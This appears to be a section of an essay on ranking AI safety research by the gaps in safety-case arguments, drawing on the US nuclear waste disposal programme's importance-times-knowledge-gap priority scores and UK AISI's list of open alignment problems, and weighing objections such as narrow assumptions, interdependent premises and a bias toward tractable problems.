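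In 2012 the campaign's predecessor ranked 354 issues, mainly by their importance to the safety case and how much scientists already knew. It left those with low scores out of the research programme that followed. Sevougian, Mariner and colleagues (2019), in *DOE SFWST Campaign R&D Roadmap Update*, describe a second ranking, for which about 50 experts met for three days and graded 109 research activities on the same two criteria. Their slides, *Summary of Disposal Research R&D Roadmap Update* (2019), give the score as a product:

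priority = importance to the safety case × gap in knowledge

Each activity's score is its importance (1, 3 or 5) multiplied by its gap in knowledge, which runs from 1 (well understood) to 5 (fundamental gaps). Only the maximum score of 25 counts as high priority, and 23 activities reached it.

Multiplying avoids the fault in Barrett and colleagues' formula. A topic with little importance but fundamental gaps scores 1 × 5 = 5 (low), while a topic in the middle of both scales scores 3 × 3 = 9 (medium). Adding would give both topics 6. The product is also closer to the value of information. SFWST (2019) described that value at the workshop as depending on how sensitive the repository's performance is to the information and how much the information could reduce uncertainty.

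The experts also looked for work that nobody was doing. For every high-priority activity specific to crystalline rock, researchers had either not started the work or left most of it for later years. Sevougian and colleagues then compared the current activities with the 2012 issues and found 19 high- or medium-priority issues that no activity covered. A list of activities alone would not have revealed these. In *SFWST Disposal Research R&D 5-Year Plan*, Sassani, Birkholzer and colleagues (2023) say the next full review will return to a more explicit mapping by issue. This is a reason for the rows of a table for AI to list premises rather than projects.

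The process had weaknesses that an AI version would probably share. The people who led the research drafted the grades before the workshop. The groups for the three types of rock each rated about 20% of their activities high, 30% medium-high and 50% medium. Sevougian and colleagues suggest this might show consistent standards, but each group may have graded its activities only relative to one another. If so, a high rating for salt may not mean the same as a high rating for granite. Specialists in debate and interpretability could easily do the same if each group graded its own field.

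The experts left cost out because it matters less before anyone has chosen a site, though the workshop concluded that a measure of effort would be very useful. Program direction and funding, as well as the ranking, influenced what researchers did.

Sevougian and colleagues' slides compare 12 examples between 2012 and 2019. Knowledge had improved in eight, while four still had fundamental gaps. It is hard to say how much the ranking helped, because the presenters chose the examples and nobody ran a similar programme without a ranking.

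UK AISI publishes a list of the open problems from its sketches but doesn't score or rank them. It thinks the existing problems could keep about ten times as many theorists busy as now work on alignment. Pfau, a member of its alignment team, describes a plan to fund as many attempts as possible on the important subproblems. That is sensible when nobody can predict which attempt will succeed. But a funder with a limited budget still has to turn some proposals down, and outsiders have no published ranking to check those choices against. It is unclear whether any AI organisation has chosen research from a scored list of gaps.

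### Objections to letting gaps lead

A ranking can include only gaps in the arguments that people have chosen to write. In 2012 the nuclear researchers gave low priority to criticality, a nuclear chain reaction in buried waste, because they assumed that most spent fuel would go into one type of canister. By 2019 much of it was in larger, hotter canisters that raised new questions about criticality, and four of the six activities on those canisters had high priority. AI researchers may be starting from an equally narrow set of assumptions. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report draw their definition of safety cases from the same two papers.

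Including rival arguments reduces this problem. The cyber template doesn't mention test isolation, but OpenAI's training guidelines depend on it. Arguments that a system is dangerous would add premises and partly answer Greenblatt's worry about researchers who set out to show safety. Writing down the assumption behind each low score also helps people know when to reconsider it. Sassani and colleagues report that a full reassessment of the nuclear programme happens about every seven years, which would be far too slow for AI.

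Another objection is that an argument can have a gap even when the system is safe. A premise may be true although nobody has shown it, and sometimes a developer can change the plan so that the argument no longer needs the premise, for instance by suspending a model before updating its safety case. Funders should therefore ask what harm could follow if a premise were false, and whether a different design would make the premise unnecessary. If the possible harm is serious and no other design removes the need for the premise, the gap deserves work even if the premise is probably true, because the developer can't yet tell whether it is.

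Research can't close some gaps. Nine of the 19 uncovered nuclear issues concerned the geology of a particular site, so no general study could settle them. Similarly, whether a developer will stop its system in time depends on who has the authority to do so and what the company would lose. Better training methods can't change this, but laws or contracts can, and unannounced drills can test it. These premises should stay in the table, with a note of who could deal with them, because the safety case would look more complete than it is if funders removed them.

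Ranking premises one at a time also ignores how they depend on each other. Barrett and colleagues note that one doubt may make another more likely, a single test may help settle both, or repairing one fault may make the other doubt irrelevant. They assume the doubts are independent when scoring them, and they call for a method that drops this assumption. Even when researchers can work on two problems separately, solving one may be worth little without solving the other. Suppose a case lacks two premises, and two projects each have an independent 50% chance of supplying a different one. Funding both gives a 25% chance of completing the case, while funding only one gives no chance. Ranking the projects separately would therefore give each a value of zero, so funders should rank such projects as a package.

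Finally, gaps that are easy to state tend to attract more attention than they deserve. UK AISI wants its sketches to counter researchers' preference for tractable problems, but its method favours gaps that can become well-defined problems in existing fields. It also chose honesty as its first target partly because honesty is easier to define precisely, though it also considers honesty probably necessary for the safety of superintelligent systems. The preference for tractable problems can therefore still influence which top claim researchers choose.

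Dividing by effort strengthens this preference. Under Barrett and colleagues' formula, a doubt with a probability of 0.1 and an impact of 0.01 scores 2.2 if addressing it takes only 0.05 units of effort, compared with 1.38 for undetected attacks. A funder could set aside part of its budget for making premises precise when many cases need them but nobody can yet state them as research problems. UK AISI acknowledges that many of the problems on its list are not yet concrete enough to work on, and plans to refine them.
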